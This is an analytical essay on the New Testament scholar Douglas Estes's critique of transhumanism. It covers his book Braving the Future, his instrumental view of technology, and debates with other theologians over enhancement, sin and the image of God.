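# Douglas Estes on transhumanism, human enhancement and the image of God

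## Who Douglas Estes is and the terms of the debate

Douglas Estes is an American New Testament scholar and former pastor who writes about what new technology means for Christian belief. Much of that writing concerns transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, limited intelligence and death. Estes calls himself a tech optimist and welcomes many of the same inventions as transhumanists, but he rejects transhumanism because he sees it as an attempt at a humanity that no longer needs God. He sets out his views most fully in *Braving the Future: Christian Faith in a World of Limitless Tech* (2018), a popular book for churchgoers.

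Christians teach that God made human beings in his own image, so for them a plan to remake human beings raises questions of doctrine as well as medical ethics.

### Career and writings

Estes trained in science before theology. He took a bachelor's degree at the Virginia Military Institute. The degree was in chemistry, according to *Douglas Estes, PhD*, a profile by AI and Faith, which he joined as an adviser in 2021. He then earned two master's degrees at Southeastern Seminary, followed by a doctorate at the University of Nottingham. He also spent sixteen years in pastoral ministry. By 2017 he was teaching New Testament and practical theology at South University in Columbia, South Carolina. He later taught at Friends University while editing for the publisher Lexham Press, according to Friendship Press's author page *Douglas Estes*. He is now associate professor of religion at New College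 of Florida.

Most of Estes's scholarship is on the Gospel of John and on how questions work in New Testament Greek. He has also written about technology since *SimChurch* (2009), a book about churches in virtual worlds. He comes to human enhancement as a Bible scholar and a pastor, and he also has a family reason for his interest. In MennoMedia's *Should the Church embrace or be wary of technology?* (2018), the publisher's announcement of *Braving the Future*, he recalls that his father, a former NASA engineer, could not learn to use a computer with a mouse. He adds that he shudders to think how ignorant he will look beside his own grandchildren.

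His work on transhumanism and its neighbouring subjects runs as follows:

- February 2017: an article, *Does 'The Image of God' Extend to Robots, Too?* in Christianity Today (2017), on the image in which people build robots. Estes wants designers to aim at machines that can relate and love, beyond merely taking orders.
- 27 April 2017: a 38-minute podcast, Christianity Today's *Can Christians Affirm Transhumanism?* (2017), in which he warns Christians against dismissing transhumanism as science fiction.
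- October 2018: *Braving the Future*, from the Mennonite publisher Herald Press.
- 25 October 2018: an interview about the book with the writer Dorcas Cheng-Tozun, Christianity Today's *He Makes Everything Beautiful in Its Time—Including Tech* (2018), where he explains his theory of technology.
- 2019: a journal essay, *Sin and the Cyborg*, on whether a posthuman could sin. Estes argues there that technology cannot cure sin.
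- 14 October 2019: a talk, "ProTech and ProChurch", before the Center for Pastor Theologians' *2019 Theology Conference*, which took technology and human identity as its theme.
- 2022: "Why We Get Technology Wrong", a chapter in *Techne*, an essay collection that shares the conference's title.
- 2022: "Postdigital Humans: Technology and Divine Design", a chapter in which he argues that "life on earth is innately technological" and that people are already cyborgs, mixtures of organism and machine, because a creator God made them to create.
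- 2026: *Artificial Intelligence for Bible Translation and Interpretation*, a volume he edited, with his own chapter "AI in the Bible? A Way Forward".
- August 2026: *40 Bible Passages about AI*, which he edited with the AI researcher Marcus Schwarting. More than twenty scholars contributed, according to J. David Stark, who wrote two of its essays.

Nearly everything Estes has published on transhumanism by name dates from 2017 to 2019, which matters to anyone who wants to know what he thinks now. The first of his 2022 chapters is about technology in general, the second returns to what technology makes of human beings, and his two 2026 books deal with artificial intelligence and the Bible. Estes and Schwarting discussed the second of these books on a podcast, AI and Faith's *How to Use the Bible to Guide Our Artificial Intelligence Decisions*. The 2018 book remains the main source for his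 views on improving or replacing the human body.

### How *Braving the Future* works

Each of the book's eight chapters takes up one technology. Estes starts with virtual reality and goes on to machines that run without a human operator, the editing of genes, and artificial intelligence. The second half of the book covers devices that link brains to computers, robots that can think, nanotechnology and finally cybernetics. The chapters move from the nearest technology to the most distant. Virtual reality was already on sale in 2018, while cybernetics, the merging of bodies with machinery, may be a long way off. Jon Sherwood, who outlines the chapters in a *Book Review* for the Christian site Renew.org, adds that Estes pairs each technology with a recent science fiction film.

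Estes thinks film audiences have been taking in transhumanist ideas for years without knowing the word. He calls transhumanism "one of the main ingredients baked into the cake of Hollywood movies", and gives *X-Men* and *Transcendence* as examples. So he can use a film both to show how a machine might work and to bring out what viewers already assume about it, as Ted Lewis notes in Mennonite World Review's *Book review*. Estes then turns to doctrine. The reviewer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, says he repeatedly applies the doctrines of redemption, God's unlimited power and knowledge, and aseity (existence that depends on nothing else, which Christian theology ascribes to God alone). Estes also argues that the faster the world changes, the harder it gets to apply a biblical truth to daily life, so the casual Bible reading that once sufficed will no longer be enough.

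The Gospel Coalition's reviewer objects to the book's emphasis on the future. Estes gives a good deal of space to the singularity, an event he thinks is possibly not far off, when "the power of technology approaches the infinite". The reviewer complains that this leaves less room for what AI was already doing in 2018, such as guiding drones in war or treating home loan applicants unequally by race. Readers may come away thinking that revolutionary machines are still to come, when they already own one. Sherwood, who admires the book, also worries that people uncomfortable with technology may dismiss it as science fiction. The complaint about emphasis seems fair, but Estes does seem interested in existing technology. His plan starts from a technology that people already owned, and when Christianity Today asked him in October 2018 how urgent the matter was, he pointed to facial recognition in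 American airports.

### Transhumanism, the posthuman and enhancement

Transhumanists hope to give people longer lives and quicker minds. Many also want to improve people's emotional, moral and even spiritual abilities, and expect that enough such changes would produce a posthuman, a being descended or developed from humans but changed so much that "human" may no longer describe it. The term doesn't specify how much change is enough, and nobody has settled the question. A person with one implant is plainly still human, but a mind that runs on a computer and has never had a body is a much harder case.

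Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human abilities above the normal range, whereas therapy restores them. An artificial leg that lets an amputee walk is therapy, but one that let its owner outrun every unaided sprinter would be enhancement. Editing an embryo's genes to give the child exceptional intelligence would also be enhancement. The distinction is not always this clear. A vaccine doesn't treat an illness but gives a healthy body new resistance, yet few people would put it in the same category as editing embryos for intelligence.

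A person can favour enhancement without being a transhumanist. Someone might want better memory for the old but not want humanity to leave its present form behind. Estes relies on this distinction. In *Braving the Future* he describes transhumanism as more than an advance in people's power to shape the world, since its goal, he writes, "is to redefine what it means to be human". He objects to that goal, but he can still look forward to many of the inventions.

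Theologians disagree about whether anyone could reach the goal. An essay for the Henry Center, an evangelical research centre, describes two positions on gene editing, research into ageing and similar work, which it groups together as "biological transhumanism". Some people think such work alters human nature, for good or ill. Others hold that humans cannot change human nature, but that technology could turn actual human beings into something at odds with it. Christian critics may therefore fear different things, either that people might lose their nature or that they would keep it and live against it.

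### The image of God

In Genesis 1:26–27 God decides to make humankind in his image and likeness, gives them dominion over the fish, the birds and the other animals, and creates them male and female. Genesis 9 and the letter of James also mention the idea, but none of these passages defines the image. Theologians have interpreted it in three main ways, and the Henry Center essay names defenders or examples of each.

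On one reading, the image of God is a capacity that humans have and animals lack, or have far less of. This capacity is usually said to be reason, though some suggest language or the ability to worship. The essay refers to the French theologian Henri Blocher on this point. Genesis 1 mentions no such capacity, so readers who hold this view infer it from what seems to set people apart.

The Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth takes a relational view, in which people bear the image in their relationship with God and with one another. He emphasizes the verse's words "male and female".

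The remaining view takes the image to be an office: God appoints human beings to rule creation on his behalf. Its evidence is the command about dominion, which comes in the same passage as the image. The essay cites Richard Lints and David Kelsey for this reading. They belong to a line of interpreters who see royal, priestly and prophetic callings in the opening of the Bible. The terms can mislead, because the Henry Center essay classes these callings as "functions", while Nathan Barczi, another contributor to *Techne*, defends what he calls a vocational view against a functional one. According to Cameron Bonin, who reviewed the collection for Liberty University (2024), Barczi holds that what distinguishes humanity "is not in the first instance a set of capacities, but a calling". The functional view he opposes therefore seems to be the capacity reading.

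Barczi has a practical reason for caring. If the image of God were reason, embryos would have a weak claim to it because they cannot reason, and people with severe dementia raise the same difficulty. A calling from God does not depend on brain development.

Enhancement raises a different problem for each reading of the image of God. Capacities come in degrees, so anyone who equates the image with reason must explain why a drug that improved reasoning would not make its user more like God, and why a sufficiently intelligent machine would not also bear the image. The relational reading avoids the first problem, since an implant neither earns nor forfeits God's regard, but its defenders must still say whether God would have that relationship with a posthuman. If the image is an office of ruling, toolmaking seems to be part of the job, and the concern is that the rulers will hand their work over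 to machines. In his 2017 article, Estes gives more weight to relationship with God than to reason or moral sense.

### Tools, or forces beyond control

Estes distinguishes two theories of how technology affects people, which he treats as the ends of a continuum. On the instrumental view, technology is a tool whose effects depend on how people choose to use it. On the determinist view, technology, once released, shapes people and society beyond their control. Estes observes that many Christian thinkers lean toward the determinist end. He leans toward the instrumental end for a moral reason: "I think we cannot release personal responsibility from the equation."

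In the 2018 interview, Estes uses the example of a Japanese manufacturer's robot that installs drywall. On the instrumental view, if the robot is for sale and he needs a wall, he can choose whether to use it. Estes grants that the market and the people around him will influence his choice, but he still makes the decision, as he would if he reprogrammed the robot to steal. On the determinist view, the same pressures eventually take the decision away from him. Other ways of doing the job disappear, and anyone who wants to repair a house has to use the robot.

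Put this way, the two sides disagree partly about whether a homeowner some decades from now will still be able to find a person to hang the drywall at a bearable price. The example also covers only the homeowner's side. A drywall installer who loses the trade never had the choice that Estes describes. Estes says the robot will affect "the whole issue of work", but he leaves the installer out when he explains the theory.

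Cheng-Tozun, who had endorsed the book on its Herald Press page, pressed Estes on the weak point. A traveller can hardly decline facial recognition at an airport except by not flying. Estes agreed that "just don't fly" is too simple an answer, but said that in a democracy enough people can object. He recalled that an outcry over airport body scanners had led to changes in the technology. "In a free society, instrumentalism still works," he said, but in China that becomes much harder. This is a large concession, because a theory about what technology is should hold in every country, and Estes's version depends on whether citizens have the political power to refuse.

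Earlier in the same conversation, Estes also said that the world will keep moving forward whether Christians like it or not, and he compared them to missionaries, who waste their time if they argue with the local culture. This view is close to determinism about society, though it leaves individual believers free to pray about a device and decline it. When Cheng-Tozun asked whether Christians should also try to shape the culture, he agreed and said this was a major reason he wrote the book, an answer only loosely consistent with his earlier one.

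Estes's optimism has limits. He thinks technology amplifies what people already want to do. It makes a healer better at healing, but it also strengthens what he believes is people's natural rebellion against God's goodness. He expects people to misuse every new technology.

*Braving the Future* does not present the determinist case at full strength. Lewis was struck that it never engages Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist and lay theologian who argued that modern technique follows its own logic whatever its users intend. Lewis guesses that Estes found Ellul too pessimistic. *Theology and Technology*, in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, poses a milder challenge by defining technology as tools and machines together with the skills, attitudes and social structures that grow up around them. On that definition, a man who turns down the drywall robot still lives with the technology,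 because builders, lenders and neighbours in his town have arranged their affairs around it.

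## What transhumanists hope for and why Estes objects

### The case for enhancement

Doctors already try to prevent heart disease, cancer and dementia, all of which become far more common with age. In that sense medicine has long fought ageing one illness at a time, and transhumanists see no good reason to treat only the illnesses. In *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, which she last revised in 2020, Vita-More (1983) calls ageing itself a disease. If she is right, a drug that slowed ageing would be therapy, and an objection to enhancement would not apply to it.

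Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) set out a wider programme in *The Transhumanist Declaration*, which the organisation Humanity+ adopted in a modified form in 2009. They hope to overcome "aging, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering, and our confinement to planet Earth". They want individuals to have wide choice over memory aids, life extension, reproductive technology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). They also warn that humanity could realistically lose most or all of what it values if technology is misused, and they want heavy funding for work to reduce that risk.

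The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to write the Declaration, argues in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* (2008) that some posthuman ways of living would be very worthwhile, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for human beings. In a passage that appears in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, he asks readers to imagine their 170th birthday. They feel stronger than ever, have invented new art forms, and listen to music that is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. The picture is persuasive partly because it is hard to name an age at which a healthy, happy person should want to stop living.

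One worry is that nobody knows what an improved human being should be like. Bostrom replies in *Human Genetic Enhancements* that people could begin with changes that open more possibilities than they close, such as longer active lives, better memory and greater intellect, which would help them work out what to do next. Transhumanists differ in how far they want to go. Levin (2024) notes in *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical* that the label covers a range of agendas, but that a prominent version aims to raise intelligence and lifespan until people would count as "godlike". That version seems closest to the one Estes has in mind.

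### Christians who call themselves transhumanists

Some Christians accept much of this programme for religious reasons. In *Who We Are*, members of the Christian Transhumanist Association say they are transhumanists because of their faith. They define transhumanism very broadly, as the belief that people should use science and technology to improve the world, including humanity. The association's *Christian Transhumanist Affirmation* adds that Christ calls them to work against "illness, hunger, oppression, injustice, and death". On this view, a scientist who lengthens healthy life takes part in God's renewal of creation, much as a nurse or a famine relief worker does.

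*Theological Anthropology in Christian Transhumanism* makes a fuller argument, starting from the claim that the image of God is "dynamic and developmental", so people are born unfinished and grow towards the likeness of Christ. It counts biotechnology, medicine and neural enhancement among the things that help them grow, alongside spiritual disciplines, education and just government. It also argues that improving the human condition can be a redemptive act "if done in love". But according to the essay, Christian transhumanists regard the body as essential to a person, affirm the reality of sin and do not expect technology to make them immortal.

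They also think secular transhumanists have kept a hope for the future that many churches have let go. An evangelical whom the theologian Ted Peters interviewed for Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* finds it hard to name another modern movement that takes biblical images of the future, such as the lion lying down with the lamb, seriously as something to work for.

### The charge of self-sufficiency

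Estes begins his case against transhumanism with ordinary products. His examples on page 47 of *Braving the Future*, in a passage that Jon Sherwood quotes in his *Book Review*, include Tylenol, virtual reality and salt water pools. Each new invention, Estes writes, gives culture an excuse to whisper, "You've got everything you need." People get used to the thought that they lack nothing, and transhumanists then make that a goal. On Estes's account, they suggest that human beings are all that matters in the universe and must evolve to a further phase "so that we can be truly self-reliant". Estes detects in this "a spirit of aseity", meaning existence that depends on nothing else. If only God exists in that way, people who want to be self-reliant in that sense are claiming what no creature can have.

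According to Ted Lewis's *Book Review*, Estes also predicts that future technologies will become superior to humanity because "humanity cannot accept the God who already is superior to us." People who resent one superior would not normally build another, so this reasoning makes more sense if they resent having a superior they did not make and cannot switch off. The claim is hard to check as an explanation of why engineers build intelligent machines, because they would mention money, curiosity and usefulness, while Estes is describing a motive they may not know they have.

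Other critics have reached a similar diagnosis. *The Heaven of the Transhumanists*, an essay in Genealogies of Modernity, calls transhumanism an effort to achieve autonomy, and draws on the Catholic philosopher William Desmond, who finds in modern thought a wish to be free "from submission to what is superior". But the essay also quotes the transhumanist Max More, who looks forward to posthumans free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, and a person can want all of this without wanting to be free of God. The Declaration also fits Estes's description badly. Baily and colleagues advocate the well-being of all sentient creatures, including animals and any future artificial minds, and acknowledge duties to later generations, which does not sound like a belief that only human beings matter. Estes may mean only that they leave God out, which they do, but a religious reader can add God, as the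 Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity Plus and the Transhumanist Declaration* tries to do.

No enhancement could deliver aseity either. A person of 170 with a dozen implants would still depend on surgeons, electricity and spare parts, as well as food and air. So Estes's objection must be to an attitude. The Tylenol example supports this reading, since he is surely not asking readers to give up painkillers. Two people might take the same pill, one thankful to God and the other convinced of needing nobody. The objection gives both something to think about, but a Christian could not use it to decide which enhancements to refuse.

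The charge mostly fails against Christian transhumanists. They deny that technology is their saviour, and the essay on theological anthropology includes the statement that "only grace transforms". Estes comes close to being a transhumanist under their broad definition, so part of the disagreement is about the word. Winyard makes a stronger objection in *Transhumanism* (2020). He argues that transhumanists seek to overthrow all limits and would overturn the moral and physical boundaries God has set for his creatures, and he extends this criticism to the Christian association. His objection does not depend on anyone's attitude, but it does require some way to tell a boundary that God has set from a limit that people merely happen to have. For example, short sight is a physical limit, but nobody thinks that correcting it with spectacles crosses a boundary set by God.

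The Yale theologian Miroslav Volf argues that relying on God need not compete with relying on technology. In Christianity Today's *The Transhumanist Question* (2025), he recalls a class in which a secularist colleague held up a blood pressure pill and concluded that modern medicine works better than God. Volf replied that neither of them believed in a god who is incompatible with human inventiveness. The God he believes in makes that inventiveness possible. He points out that Adam and Eve got their food in Eden by working the garden, and that God was at work in what they did. If Volf is right, a new medicine is not evidence that people can do without God, even if the surrounding culture suggests it is.

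### Pride, and whether being human is enough

The South African theologian Kotzé (2020), in *A Christian Doctrine of Sin and Transhumanism in the Public Sphere*, also objects to human self-assertion, but starts from Reinhold Niebuhr's idea that people are anxious because they know they are limited and vulnerable. For Niebuhr, this anxiety is not itself a sin and is also the root of human creativity, but it tempts people to pride. Kotzé sees that pride in transhumanism's crossing of boundaries and in the presumption of deciding which limits to remove, which traits to improve and who may have the results.

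This is more useful than a general charge of self-reliance, because a Christian may trust God completely and still be wrong to choose another person's genes. Kotzé also reports the opposite argument, that people who refuse to use the tools at hand may be failing in a God-given responsibility. Lee Silver, whom she quotes, infers a duty to alter human genes "for therapeutic ends". That duty covers healing, but extending it to enhancement would take a further argument.

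Kotzé's remedy for pride is to appreciate human vulnerability. Because people are fragile, they need one another and have claims on one another's care. Appreciating vulnerability also draws attention to disabled people, whose traits enhancers might be the first to eradicate, and to the many people who could not afford the technology. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had argued that enhancement would only exchange some forms of vulnerability for others. Kotzé answers that this puts too much trust in people's ability to tell which ones are worth losing. But she also writes that vulnerability calls for ethical action and is not something to reduce through technology. As it stands, that claim would count against antibiotics, so she would need to say which vulnerabilities are worth keeping.

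Transhumanists are familiar with the charge of pride. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom traces it to Greek myth, where Zeus punishes Prometheus for giving fire to humans. Bostrom observes that the theft permanently improved the human condition. Few people would give up fire, so the story offers some support to both sides.

Volf disagrees with Bostrom more fundamentally, about whether people should try to overcome being merely human at all. He writes that there is beauty and goodness in "being human and no more", as there is in being an eagle or a dolphin. His main reason is the incarnation, the Christian belief that God became a human being in Jesus and so made human finitude holy. He adds that people who want to become gods through knowledge, power and bliss have a false picture of God, who in Jesus took on human limits and served others. Estes objects that transhumanists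 want what belongs to God alone, while Volf argues that they also misunderstand what is most godlike, which he takes to be self-giving love.

The comparison with eagles proves less than it seems to, because Bostrom could accept that it is good to be human and still think it better to be posthuman. He and Volf may also disagree less in practice than in principle. Volf does not rule out "upgrades", even tools that people integrate into their bodies. Bostrom, as Volf quotes him, counts as posthuman anyone with at least one general capacity, such as health span, far beyond what people can now attain without new technology. A woman who lived in good health to 170 and spent the time caring for her neighbours would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition, and it is not clear that Volf would object.

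### The argument from sin

Estes's other objection would apply even if every transhumanist were humble. If technology amplifies whatever people want, and they naturally want to rebel against God, then more power lets them do more without making them good. Estes told Christianity Today in 2018 that technology is good only when it amplifies something good, and that this "only comes from honoring God, not ourselves." He traced the pattern back to Genesis, where some of the earliest uses of technology served neither people nor God. According to The Gospel Coalition's reviewer, he concludes in *Braving the Future* that people should consider a technology's likely consequences as they develop it.

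The argument does not show that technology makes the world worse. If technology strengthens the healer as well as the thief, whether it does more harm than good depends on the case. The argument also assumes that people's desires are fixed before a new technology arrives. Brent Waters, a theologian whom Kotzé discusses, agrees that new technology satisfies desires people already had, but he adds that using it prompts new desires, which prompt further inventions. If so, a gene clinic might give parents new ambitions for their children as well as serve the ones they already have.

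A more direct transhumanist answer is that amplification describes a tool well, but enhancement is meant to change the person who uses the tool. Estes addresses that possibility in "Sin and the Cyborg: On the (Im)Peccability of the Posthuman", an eleven-page essay published in the *Bulletin of Ecclesial Theology* in 2019. Peccability is the capacity to sin, and a being that cannot sin is impeccable. In the issue's editorial, Matthew Mason summarises the essay as a critique of transhumanist optimism, which argues that sin does terrible damage to human life and that no technology can repair it.

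A posthuman might be unable to sin for either of two reasons. It might no longer be a moral agent, which would be no achievement, because a dishwasher cannot sin either. Or it might always see what is right and want to do it. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but if Estes's thesis is correct, technology cannot bring it about.

### Could technology make people good?

Moral enhancement is the use of drugs, gene editing or brain devices to improve people's character or conduct. Bostrom's proposal to start with memory and intellect is a modest step in this direction, because he expects cleverer people to choose more wisely. Ted Peters, whose position is close to Estes's, doubts that this would be enough. In a 2019 article he argues that transhumanists are wrong to think intelligence can redeem people, and that only love can transform them. Everyday experience partly supports him, since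 intelligent people often see what is right but fail to do it, and some use their intelligence to find excuses.

A treatment that changed motives would be a better test. Suppose a safe drug made violent people gentle and selfish people generous. Estes could still say that it had not cured sin, because he understands sin as rebellion against God, and a gentle and generous person may have no interest in God. That reply is consistent, but no experiment could count against it. It also gives a secular transhumanist no reason to reject the drug, since reducing assaults would be worthwhile whether or not it brought anyone closer to God. Christians support schools and courts on similar grounds, without expecting either to abolish sin. So the argument works against people who expect enhancement to save humanity, but it is much weaker against those who think only that enhancement would help, as most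 Christian transhumanists seem to.

Kotzé's question about who decides is a bigger problem for moral enhancement. The people designing the drug would have to decide what counts as good character using their own unenhanced judgment. A government might well prefer obedience to courage. Kotzé cites the ethicist Paul Ramsey, who asked whether human beings would ever be "wise enough" to alter themselves successfully. Parents and teachers face the same problem and nobody thinks they should stop, but a child can grow up and reject a bad teacher's lessons, while a change to the brain or the genes may be harder to undo.

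Volf worries about freedom. He fears that people who try to eliminate all suffering may want a world like the one in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens have been so conditioned that they cannot help behaving as they ought. But the inability to sin cannot be all that is wrong with that world, since Augustine taught at the end of *The City of God* that the redeemed in heaven will be unable to sin and will be more free for it. The trouble must be partly that Huxley's citizens have become good at contentment and compliance, and partly that the state conditioned them before they could object. A man who chooses to take a drug because he wants to stop hurting his family is in a very different position.

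## Whether technology can make a person less human

Estes set out his account of the image of God in a Christianity Today article about robots in February 2017, twenty months before *Braving the Future* appeared. He begins with *Westworld*, a story about lifelike machines that people use for entertainment. Audiences of the 1970s film felt little for the robots, but the makers of the recent television version encourage sympathy for them. Estes expected attitudes towards real robots to change in the same way. The European Union had just begun to discuss "electronic personhood" for the most advanced AI, and he cites 1994 experiments in which people acted socially towards computers that could not yet talk back.

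If machines were going to seem more and more like persons, Estes needed to say what makes a human being human. He rejects one obvious candidate, morality, writing that it may set people apart from other animals, "but it is not who we are." He draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom moral agency involves distinguishing what one should do from what one does. Estes thinks machines are beginning to have something that at least resembles this agency. Self-driving cars, for example, make life-or-death decisions about when to stop.

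Estes draws on the theologian Abraham van de Beek to explain who people are. According to van de Beek, people who look inward see only an illusion, an identity they have made up to cover their real one. They can discover the real one only by denying themselves and looking outward to their Creator. Estes concludes that "What makes us human is the divine design itself", and he treats standards for living as an important but secondary part of being human.

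Estes says God could justly have made people as servants, to make his own life better, but instead gave them "the ability to relate and love, not just receive commands." Estes thinks that because people can also reject love, they are not the kind of creature God could exploit. The robots in the films are exploitable because people built them that way, and Estes asks designers to follow God's example instead. He does not say whether a robot that could love would bear the image of God.

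This account comes closest to the relational reading of the image, and Estes does not mention reason or dominion over the animals. But he combines two separate ideas, a relationship with God and the ability to relate and love. Van de Beek finds identity in the relationship, which God could maintain with a newborn or someone with advanced dementia. People have the ability to relate and love in different degrees and can lose it. They would also share it with machines if designers ever built the robots Estes hopes for. Whether technology could take away what makes someone human depends on which idea matters more, and Estes did not have to choose between them in his article on robots.

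### The passage about the body

In the last chapter of *Braving the Future*, Estes writes that the more people use technology and commit to it, the more it "makes us a little less human" (p. 195, quoted in The Gospel Coalition's review). By the time of the singularity, he writes, they will have handed their bodies over to "a synthetic biology that literally changes who we are". He expects them to look, take in information and think differently, and says that "if it goes far enough, we will barely be human."

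The opening claim covers technology in general, and Estes told Christianity Today in the month the book came out that all of culture and civilization is based on technology. He can hardly believe that every use of it makes people less human, since a modern surgeon would then be less human than a Bronze Age shepherd. In the 2017 article he says that people "naturally create as God created" because they bear God's image, so making things is part of living as God intended. It would be odd if inventing a plough expressed that image but using one made people less human.

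The important word for Estes may be "commit". Someone who commits to technology might trust it as a Christian should trust God, which is the self-reliance that Estes objects to elsewhere. This would explain the opening claim, but a person can trust a telephone too much without replacing any part of the body.

Estes describes a change that works "from the outside in". People first replace their flesh with something synthetic. The new body has different senses, so different information reaches the mind, and in time they think differently too. On this reading, a synthetic body changes the person as well as their appearance. Estes does not explain why these changes would make someone less human rather than an unfamiliar kind of human.

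*Homo Prostheticus*, an essay on brain-computer interfaces in the bioethics journal *Dignitas*, opens with the writer's daughter Ashley, who gradually went deaf in her twenties and received a cochlear implant. A processor behind her ear turns sound into electrical impulses, and a wire through her skull carries them to the auditory nerve. Moments after the device came on, her parent said "I love you", and she answered, "You sound like a glockenspiel!"

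An implant in Ashley's head changed how she takes in information, and Estes lists that kind of change among those that lead towards being barely human. Yet the implant let her hear that her parent loved her. If the ability to relate and love is central to God's design, it is hard to see how the device made her even a little less human. Estes could reply that he has far more drastic changes in mind. But then the amount of machinery cannot be the test, and he would have to say which changes damage a person.

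### The Gospel Coalition's objection

The Gospel Coalition's reviewer praises much of the book but calls the passage a "dangerous conclusion". The reviewer finds it ironic that Estes spends most of the book teaching that God created human beings uniquely, in his own likeness, and then describes a future in which they become less human. The reviewer suggests that Estes may want to shock readers' consciences into action, but writes that "Regardless of intent, the assertion is false." In the reviewer's view, people who merged with machines or even downloaded their brains into synthetic bodies would still be what God made them. The reviewer also fears that talk of becoming less human will lead readers to think of people as advanced machines.

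The argument is that no technology can make anyone less human, because God made human beings what they are and declares who they are, and technology cannot change what God has made or declared. Jason Thacker, a Southern Baptist ethicist, makes a similar point to churches, writing that God has set people apart "not based on what you do but who you are".

People can sometimes take away what God has given. Christians believe that God gives life, for example, and people can kill one another. The reviewer's objection therefore requires the image to be a gift that people cannot damage. It works if the image is like being someone's daughter, which a woman remains whatever she does to herself. The objection is much less secure if the image is partly an ability, as Estes's 2017 article suggests, because abilities can fail.

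The reviewer also seems to slip between the two. A few lines after denying that technology can make people less human, the reviewer writes that a truly human life shows "the defining characteristics given by God" and uses reason to make technology that serves others and glorifies God. People show characteristics more or less well, so by that definition someone could become less truly human, which is close to what Estes wrote.

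It is also unclear whom Estes means by "we." The reviewer's objection applies to people God has already made. A woman who replaces her body piece by piece remains the person God created, at least if she survives the process. But Estes may be thinking of humanity over several generations, and a posthuman born into that world would be a new creature. The reviewer's argument does not settle whether God would give that creature his image.

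### Status and functioning

Estes could escape the contradiction by distinguishing human status from human functioning. Status is a person's standing as a human being, including a claim on other people's protection. Functioning is how well the person does what human beings are for, such as loving God and other people. A man who becomes cold and cruel has declined in functioning, but he keeps his status, and killing him would still be murder. Technology might then make people less human in the way they live without changing their status.

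Other Christian writers make a similar distinction. A reviewer of Jacob Shatzer's *Transhumanism and the Image of God*, also for The Gospel Coalition, wants Christians to see "how technology is already changing us", but treats the belief that people can fundamentally change their nature as a "cultural narrative" to resist. A biologist writing for the Henry Center quotes Paul's words that believers "are being transformed into the same image from one degree of glory to another". The image in that passage is the likeness of Christ, which people can have more or less of, so presumably they can move away from it as well as grow towards it.

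Some of Estes's language fits the distinction. "A little less" and "barely" are words of degree, and a being that is barely human is still human. His use of van de Beek also fits, since people who hide their real identity under an invented one must still have a real identity. In a line that Ted Lewis quotes in Mennonite World Review, Estes writes that people will build the new gods of technology "on the half-truth of who we are", which suggests that they misunderstand what they are more than that they lose it. In the 2018 interview, he lists "our ability to relate to [God]" among the things that stay the same whatever happens in the world.

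But the passage itself is hard to read this way. Estes writes that synthetic biology "literally changes who we are", and he used the same phrase, "who we are", in 2017 for the identity that people find in their Creator. If he means the same thing in both places, the reviewer is right that he contradicts himself. He may well be using the words more loosely in the book. But even then, if people keep their ability to relate to God, they must lose something else at the singularity, and he does not say what it is or why it belongs to being human.

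So the distinction would make a version of the passage defensible, but Estes does not draw it there. It would have been worth a sentence, because if "barely human" described status, readers might conclude that people with synthetic bodies had a weaker claim to care. Disabled people who already depend on implants could be the first to suffer from that idea.

In *What does it actually mean to be human?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Thinking Christian, the theologian Marc Cortez advises Christians to ask what a human being is before they claim that technology makes anyone less human. Estes had answered that question in 2017, but his answer concerns love and relationship with God, while the changes he lists on page 195 are to looks, senses and thinking.

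### Whether the body belongs to the image

Nathan Barczi, in his essay for the Henry Center, treats the body as part of the image of God. He argues that, whatever else the image means, Christians cannot think of it apart from the bodily life of creatures made of the same material as the "dust of the earth". His main theological reason is that the Son of God took on a human body, rose from the dead in it and still has it.

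Barczi also argues from the way people learn. In the film *The Matrix*, a few typed commands put kung fu into the hero's mind, but Barczi points out that real skill takes bodily repetition. A pianist practises scales until she no longer has to think through each step, and people learn much of what they know how to do in this way. Transhumanists see the body's limits as obstacles, but he sees them as part of how people become competent and wise.

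If Barczi is right, Estes has good reason to worry about people who let engineers remake their bodies. But the argument is much stronger against life without a body than against life in a synthetic one. A person with artificial hands would still have to practise her scales, live in one place and fail at some things. The silicon in her implants also comes from the ground. Barczi himself writes only that people who change their biology risk changing themselves "in ways that we should avoid", which is a more cautious claim than "barely human".

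Estes may not want to rely on an argument from embodiment. In Christianity Today's *Your Brain Is Not a Computer* (2018), published a month after the interview about his book, he interviews Noreen Herzfeld, who has degrees in theology and computer science. He tells her that he recently argued that theologians today put "too much emphasis on embodiment" and should go back to the soul. He adds that both are necessary, but the more a person's identity depends on the soul, the less obvious it is that a new body would change who that person is.

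Herzfeld's answer is more useful to Estes than Barczi's argument because she connects the body with love. She says that a person who empathizes sees another's difficulty, feels an emotion and then responds. In her view, someone who skipped the feeling and merely calculated a response would be acting like a sociopath. She adds that people feel emotion in the body, as when a frightened person's heart speeds up before the brain has worked out what the danger is. She concludes that people need bodies for authentic relationships.

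Combined with the 2017 article, this makes the argument on page 195 stronger. God designed people to love, love needs feeling, and feeling needs a body that responds. People who replaced that body with one that registered information but felt nothing would have lost much of what God designed them for. This explains why Ashley's implant is no threat. It also narrows the warning, which would not apply to a synthetic body that let its owner feel fear and affection. Herzfeld may tie emotion too closely to the body, because a woman paralysed from the neck down has lost much bodily sensation, but her children would not say she loves them less.

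In an essay for the ERLC, the Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission, a writer who rejects the idea of a digital afterlife states that "We are not fully human without our bodies." The writer accepts that God made people as his image-bearers, so evangelicals who share the reviewer's premise do sometimes speak of being more or less fully human, at least where the whole body is at stake.

### A tool that changes its user

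The passage also fits awkwardly with the instrumental view, which Estes adopts on pages 39 and 40 of the same book, according to The Gospel Coalition's reviewer. In the 2018 interview, he attributed to determinists the belief that "technology changes us and forces usage upon us." He leans away from that view, but on page 195 of the book he agrees with its first half when he writes that technology makes people less human and changes who they are.

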